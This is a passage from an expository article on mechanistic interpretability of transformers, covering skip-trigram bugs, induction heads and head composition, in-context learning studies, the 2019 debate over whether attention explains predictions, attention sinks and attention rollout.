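| "at" | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |

So the head also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Choosing other positive numbers doesn't help, because the two wanted entries always have the same product as the two unwanted ones (here 2.4).

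Elhage and colleagues call such entries bugs and often saw them in the tables. They think this one is probably a good trade for the model. Adding 1.5 to the logit for "bay" multiplies its odds by about 4.5, which does little harm if "bay" almost never follows "in" anyway. A second head could remove the problem, with one handling "in" and "mind" and the other "at" and "bay".

In fact, one head and the direct path can do it, because attention to "keep" takes attention away from something else. Suppose that without "keep" in the text, the head at "in" attends only to "in" itself. When "keep" appears and receives a weight p, the logit of c changes by

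p × (O(c, keep) − O(c, in))

If the OV entry from "in" to "bay" is also 3, this change is zero for "bay", and the direct path can subtract the constant 3 that the head adds whenever "in" is the present token. The same works for "at" and "mind". The bug would still appear in the "keep" column of the OV table, but not in the model's output. Elhage and colleagues identified the bugs from the tables and did not measure how much they increased the loss, so some may be harmless for this reason.

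Because of the same competition, a one-layer model isn't simply a sum of independent skip-trigrams. Position also lets it do more, as *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) found with very small models. Each text contained two names and then one of them again, and the model had to produce the name that appeared only once. After "John Mary John", the answer is "Mary". With no layers, the model guessed evenly among all six names in its vocabulary, and with one head it split its guess between the two names in the text. With two heads it solved all 60 possible sequences, which were also its training data.

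Skip-trigrams that ignore position can't solve this task. For the name that appears once to score higher than the repeated one, each name would have to raise its own logit less than it raises other names' logits, but then names missing from the text would score highest. A model that uses position can solve the task easily by adding the first two names and subtracting the third. Adhikari's trained model did something similar. One head contributed roughly the sum of the two names, and the other contributed roughly the correct name minus the wrong one, so the wrong name cancelled.

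### Does anyone fully understand a one-layer model?

Elhage and colleagues cautiously compare their understanding to that of a giant linear regression or a large database, where the algorithm is fully understood but there is far too much content for anyone to hold in their head. Two later studies suggest that the size of the tables isn't the only difficulty.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, show that a large entry in these tables may serve no purpose. They trained a one-layer model with an MLP and no normalization, then replaced the MLP with a trained substitute whose units are easier to interpret. Multiplying out all the paths turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. On the direct path, the largest weight from the token "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this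 weight only makes predictions worse. It exists because 4,096 tokens share a stream of 256 dimensions, so the model can't set each entry of the table separately.

Turner and colleagues therefore ranked the weights by their estimated effect on the model's output over real text. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. Ranking by size did far worse, although the largest weights were sometimes useful. Even so, they estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would require about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or 8 million, more than the total number of parameters in the original model.

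Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested their understanding of a model by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the model from its weights. They trained 151 one-layer, one-head models to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Path expansion gives a simple explanation of how the models work. The head attends more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. The direct path contributes almost nothing.

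One can always prove a model's accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A good explanation of the model should allow a much shorter proof that covers many inputs at once and assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Use the separate paths, and check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
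| Also use the explanation of what each path does | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also replace the QK table and the direct path with simpler approximations | 2^21 | 61.0% |

The proof with the 95.3% guarantee needs about four million times less computation than running every input, so splitting the model into paths is useful. The shorter proofs lose accuracy mainly because of small deviations from the explanation. The QK table is almost exactly a rank-one matrix, with a largest singular value about 620 times the next. But when Gross and colleagues approximated the matrices behind it separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about the OV table, because they didn't understand how its low-rank matrices produce copying.

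A guarantee of only 70% means that "attend to the largest number and copy it" doesn't explain why the small errors stay harmless. That doesn't make the explanation 30% wrong, since real errors rarely combine in the worst way. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for grading explanations in general, because an explanation scores higher for being accurate and for being simple.

### Why one layer struggles with induction

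A one-layer model can copy a token to places where it plausibly fits, but it has trouble with a slightly harder task called induction. Induction means predicting "B" after a second "A" in a text that already contains "A B", even if that pair never appeared in training. In a one-layer model, the key at "B" depends only on "B" and its position, so it doesn't encode that "A" came before it.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this into a theorem. If a one-layer transformer with h heads, dimension m and p bits of precision solves the task on every text of length n, the product h·m·p must grow at least in proportion to n. Their proof imagines two people:

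1. Alice has k bits, f_1 to f_k. Bob has a number i and must find out f_i from a single message. Alice doesn't know i, so she has to send at least k bits.
2. They form the text e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 … e_k f_k ?, in which e_i is a question mark and Bob's other symbols are zeros. Induction at the final question mark gives f_i.
3. In a one-layer model, each source adds e^score times its value to a running sum, and e^score to a running total of weights. Neither depends on the neighbouring tokens. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her own symbols and send Bob, for each head, one average vector and one total weight.
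4. Bob adds his own contributions and computes the model's answer. The message took about h·m·p bits, so h·m·p can't be much smaller than k, which is about half the length of the text.

The argument fails with two layers because the first layer can pass Bob's symbols to the positions after them, so Alice can no longer compute her sums alone. A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and a precision that grows with the logarithm of n.

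The theorem describes how the required product of head count, head size and numerical precision grows with context length. It doesn't rule out induction in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied. For their context of 2,048 tokens, the minimum product it requires is at most about 1,000, and 12 heads of size 64 with 16-bit numbers give more than 12,000. One-layer models have limits even with unlimited precision, as Kozachinskiy (2024) proved in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, though for other tasks, including composing two functions.

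*Attention with Markov* studied transformers trained on Markov chains, random sequences in which each token's probabilities depend only on the token before it. Models with two or more layers learned to estimate those probabilities from the sequence they were given. One-layer models instead learned fixed probabilities in their weights, and often got stuck predicting only how common each token is overall. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) offers a possible reason for such stalls, though it studied models that learn n-grams from context. It found that solutions that use too few earlier tokens are nearly stationary points, where the gradient is close to zero and training makes little progress. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reports that a two-layer transformer can represent induction for Markov chains of any order, including those in which the next token depends on many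 earlier ones.

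## How do attention heads in different layers work together?

In a model with two attention layers, heads in the second layer read a residual stream that already contains the first layer's output, and they can use that output in their queries, keys or values. Multiplying out the layers shows what each use does and why a second layer makes induction easy.

### Expanding two layers

Write g for a head in the first layer and h for a head in the second. A two-layer attention-only model, again ignoring normalization, is

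T = (Id ⊗ W_U) (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) (Id + Σ_g A^g ⊗ W_OV^g) (Id ⊗ W_E)

and path expansion turns this into

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_g A^g ⊗ (W_U W_OV^g W_E) + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E) + Σ_h Σ_g A^h A^g ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_OV^g W_E)

The direct path and the single-head terms have the same form as in a one-layer model. Each term in the double sum is a path through a first-layer head and then a second-layer head. With 12 heads per layer, there are 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms.

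This expansion takes the attention patterns as given, but the second layer's patterns now depend on the first layer, so they need an expansion of their own. Let x_j be the embedding at position j, and u_j the vector that a first-layer head adds there. If that is the only head in its layer, the raw score of a second-layer head is

(x_i + u_i)^T W_QK (x_j + u_j) = x_i^T W_QK x_j + u_i^T W_QK x_j + x_i^T W_QK u_j + u_i^T W_QK u_j

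| Term | Query uses | Key uses | Name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x_i^T W_QK x_j | embedding | embedding | none, as in one layer |
| u_i^T W_QK x_j | first head's output | embedding | Q-composition |
| x_i^T W_QK u_j | embedding | first head's output | K-composition |
| u_i^T W_QK u_j | first head's output | first head's output | both |

The third possibility is V-composition, in which the second head moves u_j itself. The head adds W_OV^h u_j to its output in proportion to its attention, which produces the double sum in the logits.

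A pair of heads can compose in several ways at once. Taylor counts ten kinds of term in the output of a two-layer model. Two skip the second layer, and the other eight pass through it, since each of that layer's three inputs can come from either the embedding or the first layer. Taylor warns that this sum isn't exact, because softmax doesn't act on each part of a score separately.

### Why only V-composition makes a virtual head

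Like an ordinary head, a V-composition term pairs an attention pattern, A^h A^g, with an OV matrix, W_OV^h W_OV^g. The product of the two patterns is a valid attention pattern. Each of its rows is a weighted average of rows of A^g, so the weights in each row are never negative, sum to one, and never fall on later positions. The product of the OV matrices has rank no higher than the head size. Elhage and colleagues therefore call the pair a virtual attention head.

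Suppose two heads in different layers each put 0.8 of their attention on the previous token and 0.2 on the present one. The virtual head they form then puts 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of its attention on the token two back, 0.32 on the previous token and 0.04 on the present one. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two back, and suggest that virtual heads may already provide that attention. Similarly, a head that attends to the subject of a clause and a head that attends to the previous clause could together attend to the previous clause's subject.

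Q- and K-composition change where the second head attends, because their terms enter its attention scores before the softmax. No separate part of that head's output belongs to the pair, so these compositions don't produce virtual heads. Even a virtual head is separate only when the attention patterns are held fixed, since the first head may also have influenced where the second one attends.

### The induction head

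For induction, the key at "B" must reflect the "A" before it. K-composition makes this possible in three steps:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position j to position j − 1 and writes W_OV^g x_(j−1) into the stream at j. Every position now carries a copy of its predecessor.
2. A second-layer head, the induction head, builds its query from the present token and its keys from those copies. The score is x_i^T W_QK^h W_OV^g x_(j−1). If the matrix in the middle matches tokens with themselves, the score is high wherever the token before j equals the token at i.
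3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token at j, so its logit rises.

Take a text made of a start marker followed by A B C A, and let a match give a scaled score of 4 and anything else a score of 0. At the last position, the query is "A":

| Position | Token | Predecessor written by the first layer | Score | Attention weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | start marker | start marker | 0 | 0.017 |
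| 2 | A | start marker | 0 | 0.017 |
| 3 | B | A | 4 | 0.932 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.017 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.017 |

The first position has no predecessor, so the previous-token head can only attend to the marker itself. If full attention to a token raises its logit by 5, the later head adds 4.66 to the logit for "B", 0.17 to "A" and 0.09 to "C". Without the first layer, all five attention scores would be 0 and each attention weight would be 0.2. The later head would then add 2 to "A", which occurs twice, and 1 to "B".

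In a longer text, the match needs a higher score. Among 1,000 positions, a score of 4 would put only 5% of the attention on "B", and reaching 90% would take a score of about 9.1.

This circuit doesn't depend on what A and B are, so Elhage and colleagues tested it on tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, with the sequence repeated three times. Language statistics don't help on such text, but the heads the researchers had identified still attended to the token after the earlier copy, as predicted. The matching and copying matrices of these heads also both had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues. This is further evidence because the heads had been chosen for their strong K-composition, which doesn't by itself imply positive eigenvalues.

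Taylor built the circuit by hand, using identity matrices for the matching step and a fixed attention pattern in which each position attends to the one before it. On six random vectors repeated three times, the circuit produced the attention pattern of a real induction head. In a trained head, the matching term must also be large enough that the other terms in the attention score don't obscure it.

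Some induction heads match more than one earlier token, which requires first-layer heads that attend further back. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that GPT-2 also has a version of the circuit based on Q-composition. In this version, a head in an earlier layer attends from the second "A" to the first and copies the first "A"'s position embedding to the second. The induction head's query shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to "B". This version works only if the residual stream contains position information.

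### Measuring which heads connect

To find composition from the weights alone, Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrix that reads by the matrix that writes and compare sizes. They use the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F, the square root of the sum of all squared entries:

| Type | Composition score |
| --- | --- |
| Q | ‖(W_QK^h)^T W_OV^g‖_F / (‖W_QK^h‖_F ‖W_OV^g‖_F) |
| K | ‖W_QK^h W_OV^g‖_F / (‖W_QK^h‖_F ‖W_OV^g‖_F) |
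| V | ‖W_OV^h W_OV^g‖_F / (‖W_OV^h‖_F ‖W_OV^g‖_F) |

The score is 0 if the second head reads nothing that the first one writes. Unrelated heads usually score above 0 because random subspaces overlap a little. For random matrices, the score is about 1/√d, or 0.036 in a stream of 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues measured this baseline on random matrices of the same shapes and subtracted it from the heads' scores.

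A low score doesn't rule out a connection. Suppose two heads of size 64 have singular values that are all equal. If the second reads exactly the subspace the first writes to, the score is 1/8, or 0.125. If the two subspaces share one direction and are otherwise orthogonal, the score is 1/64, or 0.016. That is below the random baseline, even though the second head reads everything the first writes along that direction. The score also counts directions that the model may never use on ordinary text.

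The first published diagram of these scores was wrong. It showed only one kind of significant composition in the two-layer model, K-composition between a single previous-token head and the induction heads. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in their software library for low-rank matrices. Measuring K-composition requires the norm of W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V, where the first two matrices belong to the second head and the last two to the first. To save time, the library moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other. This preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues but can change the norm. With P = [1 0; 0 0] and Q = [0 1; 0 0], for example, PQ has norm 1 while QP is zero.

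The faulty formula accidentally measured how far the induction head's query draws on the same subspace that the previous-token head copies from. This is large for an induction circuit and small for most other pairs, so the bug made the induction circuit stand out and hid other composition. In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition besides it. In particular, two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction doesn't change the mechanism of induction, but it shows that the claim that the model had almost no other composition was wrong.

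### Do virtual heads matter?

Even if each virtual head has little effect, all of them together might matter. Researchers normally test a component by ablation, which means replacing its output with zero or some other value and seeing what changes. A virtual head has no output of its own to replace, since it exists only in the expanded equation. Elhage and colleagues get around this by running the model several times:

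1. Run the model normally and record all attention patterns.
2. Run it with those patterns forced. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Every head then reads only the embeddings, and the logits come from the direct path alone. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. The logits now include all paths through at most one head. Record the loss.
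4. Repeat. Each further run admits paths through one more head, and the fall in loss shows how much those paths contribute.

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, adding paths through two heads (virtual heads) restored the full model but reduced the loss only slightly, so these paths mattered little even in aggregate. Paths through a single head reduced the loss much more, especially those through second-layer heads. An induction head counts as a single-head path here because the previous-token head affects only its attention pattern, which the method freezes. The result therefore covers only V-composition and doesn't show how much Q- and K-composition matter.

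It also doesn't hold for every small model. Adhikari, whose one-layer model with two heads learned to name the person mentioned only once, trained a second model on the same task with two layers of one head each. To test each kind of composition, Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from what the second head read as queries, keys or values:

| Composition removed | Fall in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
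| Q | about 100% |
| K | about 27% |
| V | about 93% |

Adhikari's abstract attributes the composition mainly to "query-key interactions", but these figures suggest that it depends on queries and values. Removing Q-composition made the model perform worse than guessing, so the ablation must have done more than remove information; it must have pushed the model towards wrong answers. The one-layer model solved the task without composition, so the task doesn't require it, and training just happened to find a solution that uses it. GPT-2 small solves the natural-language version with a longer chain of heads.

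### Twenty-three trillion paths

Expanding a deeper model works the same way. Elhage and colleagues note that one can treat the skip connection as an extra "identity head", whose pattern and OV matrix are both the identity. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a path has 13 choices at each layer. This gives the 13^12 paths, about 23 trillion, in Dong and colleagues' decomposition. The count leaves out the MLP layers and the expansion of the attention scores.

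| Heads on the path | Number of paths |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 380,160 |
| 11 | 8.9 × 10^12 |
| 12 | 8.9 × 10^12 |

More than three quarters of the paths go through at least 11 heads, so reading only the short paths leaves out nearly all the terms. That is harmless if the long paths contribute little, but counting paths can't show whether they do. Taylor gives one reason they might contribute little: each head reads and writes only a small part of the stream, so most pairs of heads in different layers could not interact at all. But Taylor also notes that the 12 heads of a layer have 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions between them, as many as the whole stream, so if they all use their full share, some must interact with heads in the next layer. In practice, researchers test groups of paths by ablation, or start from a behaviour and trace it back to the few heads that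 produce it, as with induction.

### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning means that a model uses the text it has just read to predict better, without any change to its weights. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, and followed 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters through training.

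In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the training loss. To go beyond this coincidence, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous position's key into the present one:

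k_j ← s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1), with a learned s between 0 and 1

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" changed the architecture so that each attention head could mix the previous token's key into the current token's key. This does the previous-token head's job without a second layer. With the change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning they had lacked, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training. In small attention-only models, ablating induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

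Olsson and colleagues also found heads in large models that copy repeated random tokens but do something more abstract on ordinary text. One matched words across English, French and German. Another, given lines that each followed one of four templates, put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same template. These examples make a broader role for such heads plausible, but Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their large models and rated that evidence as correlational. They also noted that other composing heads might form in the same window and contribute.

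Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that batch size and context length predict when induction heads appear during training, regardless of model size. Whether the heads form depends strongly on how often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat in the training data. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified two-layer transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameter space, and found that 3 of these dimensions account for the appearance of the induction head. In this setup, the time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length.

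The causal evidence on copying now extends to larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model also got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports heads with strong induction patterns in all eight small open models it examined. On repeated random text, the best head in each model put 87 to 98% of its attention on the right token, compared with about 1% for a random head. But removing the MLP in the same layer damaged copying at least as much as removing the head. So in models with MLPs, the two-head circuit is only part of the mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes the mechanism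 in these models as more complex but built on the same principle.

### Is in-context learning more than copying?

Many people use "in-context learning" to mean the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, rather than a falling loss. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts for a task, inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

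In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, few heads ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores. But heads with high scores on one tended to have high scores on the other, so earlier ablations of induction heads had probably removed some function-vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt few-shot accuracy badly. On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, the loss difference, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different abilities.

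The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads also depends on how a model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with models that gain layers during training and models that apply the same layers repeatedly. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary ones did, but in all three kinds, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads.

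Yin and Steinhardt also saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, and never the reverse. They suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more abstract mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this kind of dependence by training a 1-billion-parameter model with less incentive to learn induction. They left out of the loss every token that completes a pair already seen in the context, which came to 32% of all tokens. Accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than in a normally trained model, and only 1 of the 128 heads ever reached a strong induction pattern, compared with 12 under normal training. In a check early in training, leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying.

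The model still learned tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing those of Greece and China. Its accuracy averaged 19.5% over 34 such tasks, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When the examples never contained the right answer, it did better than the normal model, scoring 22.1% compared with 15.1%. It also developed function-vector heads. This kind of learning therefore doesn't require the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues saw, at least at this scale and with accuracies this low. Induction may still play some part, because training did not remove it completely.

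Some of what remained may come from the random starting weights. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The strongest induction pattern among the later, still random heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and some of the heads that responded most ended up with some of the strongest patterns after normal training. But heads with an induction pattern don't always copy. Of the ten heads with the strongest patterns in the model trained against induction, six lowered the logit of the token that a true induction head would copy.

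## Do attention weights explain what a transformer is doing?

The attention pattern is the easiest part of a transformer to look at, and a heatmap of its weights over a text looks like a ranking of the words by importance. In 2019 researchers began to debate whether it should be read that way. Their experiments mostly used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, rather than transformers.

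### The 2019 dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks with a single attention layer. A recurrent network read the text in both directions and gave each word a vector that depended on the words around it. The attention layer averaged these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, answering questions about news articles and recognizing diagnoses in hospital notes.

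If the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each word. For film reviews, the average agreement between the two rankings was 0.37, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The weights' agreement with the effect of deleting each word was about 0.30. When they replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately, the agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65.

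If attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should also give a different prediction. For each text, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and searched for the weights that differed most from the original while changing the output by no more than 0.01. These weights often emphasized entirely different words. For one negative review, the trained weights emphasized "waste" and the substitute weights emphasized "was", but the prediction was the same. Positive diabetes cases were an exception, probably because those predictions depend on a few telling words.

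Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the importance of the attention layer's own inputs. They set weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In models that averaged over sentences, removing the most attended sentence usually had a larger effect than removing a random one, but in 84 to 90% of documents neither removal changed the decision. They then removed inputs one after another until it did change. In every model whose encoder mixed neighbouring words, ranking by gradient required fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as ranking by weight did. In models with no such mixing, the weights did about as well as gradients or better.

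Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the search for substitute weights. The search found new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one possible. In their tests, some tasks did not need attention at all. On one news dataset, setting all the weights equal lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960.

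For the other tasks, they trained a whole adversary model to imitate the original's predictions with different weights. They then forced weights from several sources on a simple network that sees each word in isolation:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
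| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter, and on three of the four tasks the adversary's weights contain much less. But the adversary predicted as well as the original model. On the long reviews the adversary scored 0.906 and the original 0.902, although their weights differed by an average of 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can give a plausible account of a decision, but that these results should worry anyone who wants a faithful account, meaning one that gives the actual reason for the decision.

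None of the three studies tested a multi-layer transformer, and Serrano and Smith warn that self-attention and multiple heads may behave differently. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) adds that both sides of the debate relied mainly on experiments, so there is no theorem to apply to transformers either. The studies' numerical results shouldn't be applied to transformers, but the problem of mixing still arises, because from the second layer on, every head reads vectors that already contain information from other positions.

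### What a weight leaves out

In the circuits account, the attention weight A_ij only scales the vector W_OV x_j. That vector depends on the head's OV circuit and on what earlier layers have written at position j, and its effect on the prediction depends on what later layers do with it.

The induction pair shows that a heatmap can make an important token look almost irrelevant, in this case the first "A". In the earlier example, the text was a start marker followed by A B C A, and the induction head added 4.66 to the logit of "B". At the last position, this head puts 0.932 of its attention on "B" and only 0.017 on the first "A", while the previous-token head attends to "C".

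If we replace the first "A" with "D", the induction head no longer finds a match, so all five of its scores become 0 and it adds only 1 to the logit of "B". The induction head had attended to "B" because the previous-token head had copied the first "A" into the key at "B". The previous-token head's heatmap doesn't reveal this, because it looks the same on every text.

### Weighting by what the head moves

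A simple fix is to measure the size of the vector each source contributes, ‖A_ij W_OV x_j‖, instead of the weight alone. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, tried this on BERT, a transformer that attends in both directions. Clark and colleagues had found in 2019 that BERT's heads put a lot of weight on the separator token between passages, yet changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. This is because the separator's transformed vectors, W_OV x_j, are small. For this token, weight and transformed vector size had a rank correlation of −0.69, so they largely cancelled.

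The measure also worked better on a task with known answers. Kobayashi and colleagues used attention in a German-to-English translation model to match each English word to its German source. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with plain weights and 25.0% with vector sizes, compared with 28.4% for a standard word-alignment program. But when they matched the word being produced instead of the word just read, the layer with the largest vectors had an error rate of 83%.

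A large vector may have little effect, either because it points in a direction that no later component reads or because another source's contribution cancels it. The measure would also still miss the influence of the first "A" in the induction example, since that influence passes through the attention scores.

### Attention sinks

The separator in BERT is an early case of an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. In decoder-only models, the sink is usually the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of attention in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 goes to the start-of-text marker on a typical prompt.

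Softmax makes every row sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to move must still attend somewhere. If it attends to a source with a small value vector, it adds almost nothing to the stream. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. The marker has the smallest value vector in their example and the apostrophe the largest. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys are small too, but point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which is enough for a high score. (Lengths of keys and values depend partly on how a head's matrices happen to be factored, so ‖W_OV x_j‖ is a safer measure.)

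The first token's stream vector, by contrast, is enormous. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these massive activations produce sinks in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first position can attend only to itself, so each early attention layer applies the same linear map there in every text. This pushes the stream vector towards a particular direction.
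2. An early MLP layer responds to that direction by writing values in the thousands to a few coordinates. In the seven models tested, over 98% of vocabulary tokens set this off when placed first.
3. The values stay in the stream until one of the last layers writes their negatives.
4. In between, normalization divides the vector by its size, which these few values dominate. The result is almost the same vector whatever the token was, so its key is nearly constant and heads can learn queries that match it.

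*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) also points to the first position's isolation, which keeps its value vector from mixing with any other. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* argues that sinks result from massive activations rather than from softmax, because sinks appear only in the layers after the activations do.

That order of events doesn't show that sinks need massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalization. In the table, perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The sink ratio is roughly the share of heads with a strong sink.

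| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before each layer (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each layer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The attention sinks remained even when massive activations were largely gone. So these activations are one way to produce a sink, and models learn another when the architecture blocks them.

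Barbero and colleagues think sinks are useful because they limit how much positions mix. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a text given to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model without the start marker than with it. Removing the marker may also disrupt a model trained with it, so the experiment doesn't isolate mixing. Still, a sink can matter a lot even if it contributes a tiny vector, because removing it shifts the attention it received to other tokens. A sink's content may matter too, since *BOS Summary* (2026) cites evidence that in models that process images and text, sinks hold global information that affects the output.

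### Following attention through the layers

Weights in a single layer can't show that information reached a position in two steps. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace it back to the input. Attention rollout averages the heads in each layer, mixes the average pattern A equally with the identity to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the layers together:

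Â = ½ A + ½ Id  and  rollout = Â_L … Â_2 Â_1

Attention flow uses the same Â but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the maximum flow from an input token to an output position.

They tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer without a causal mask, which predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. As a reference, they blanked out each word and measured the change in the prediction. Last-layer attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with this reference, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to judge sentiment, the two methods did only slightly better than plain weights, with correlations with gradients of 0.13 and 0.14, compared with 0.09 for the weights.

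Expanding rollout's product into paths gives the same routes through the layers as in an attention-only transformer, but with every W_OV replaced by a positive constant. Rollout therefore treats a head that copies a token, one that erases it and one that does nothing as equivalent. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout also gives the same attribution whichever output is being explained.

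In the induction example, rollout recovers the first "A", giving it a share of 0.24. But it gives "B" the same share, the last "A" 0.25 and "C" 0.26, even though replacing "C" would not change the logit of "B".

Attention sinks make this worse. If every position after the first put 80% of its attention on the first token, rollout over 12 layers would assign that token 99.8% of the total. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods favour early tokens in decoders and would need to be corrected for this. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a decoder and tested it on finding the relevant words in question-answering passages. Rollout's average precision was 23.1%, compared with 73.7% for the paper's own method, which changes attention scores and measures the effect on the output.

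### Why did the head attend there?

All these repairs take the weights as given. To explain the weights, Kamath and colleagues split the scores into products of features at the two positions. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to write each stream vector as a sum of a few features, supplies the features. If feature a has direction f_a and strength s_a at the destination, and feature b has direction f_b and strength s_b at the source, the pair adds

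s_a s_b f_a^T W_QK f_b

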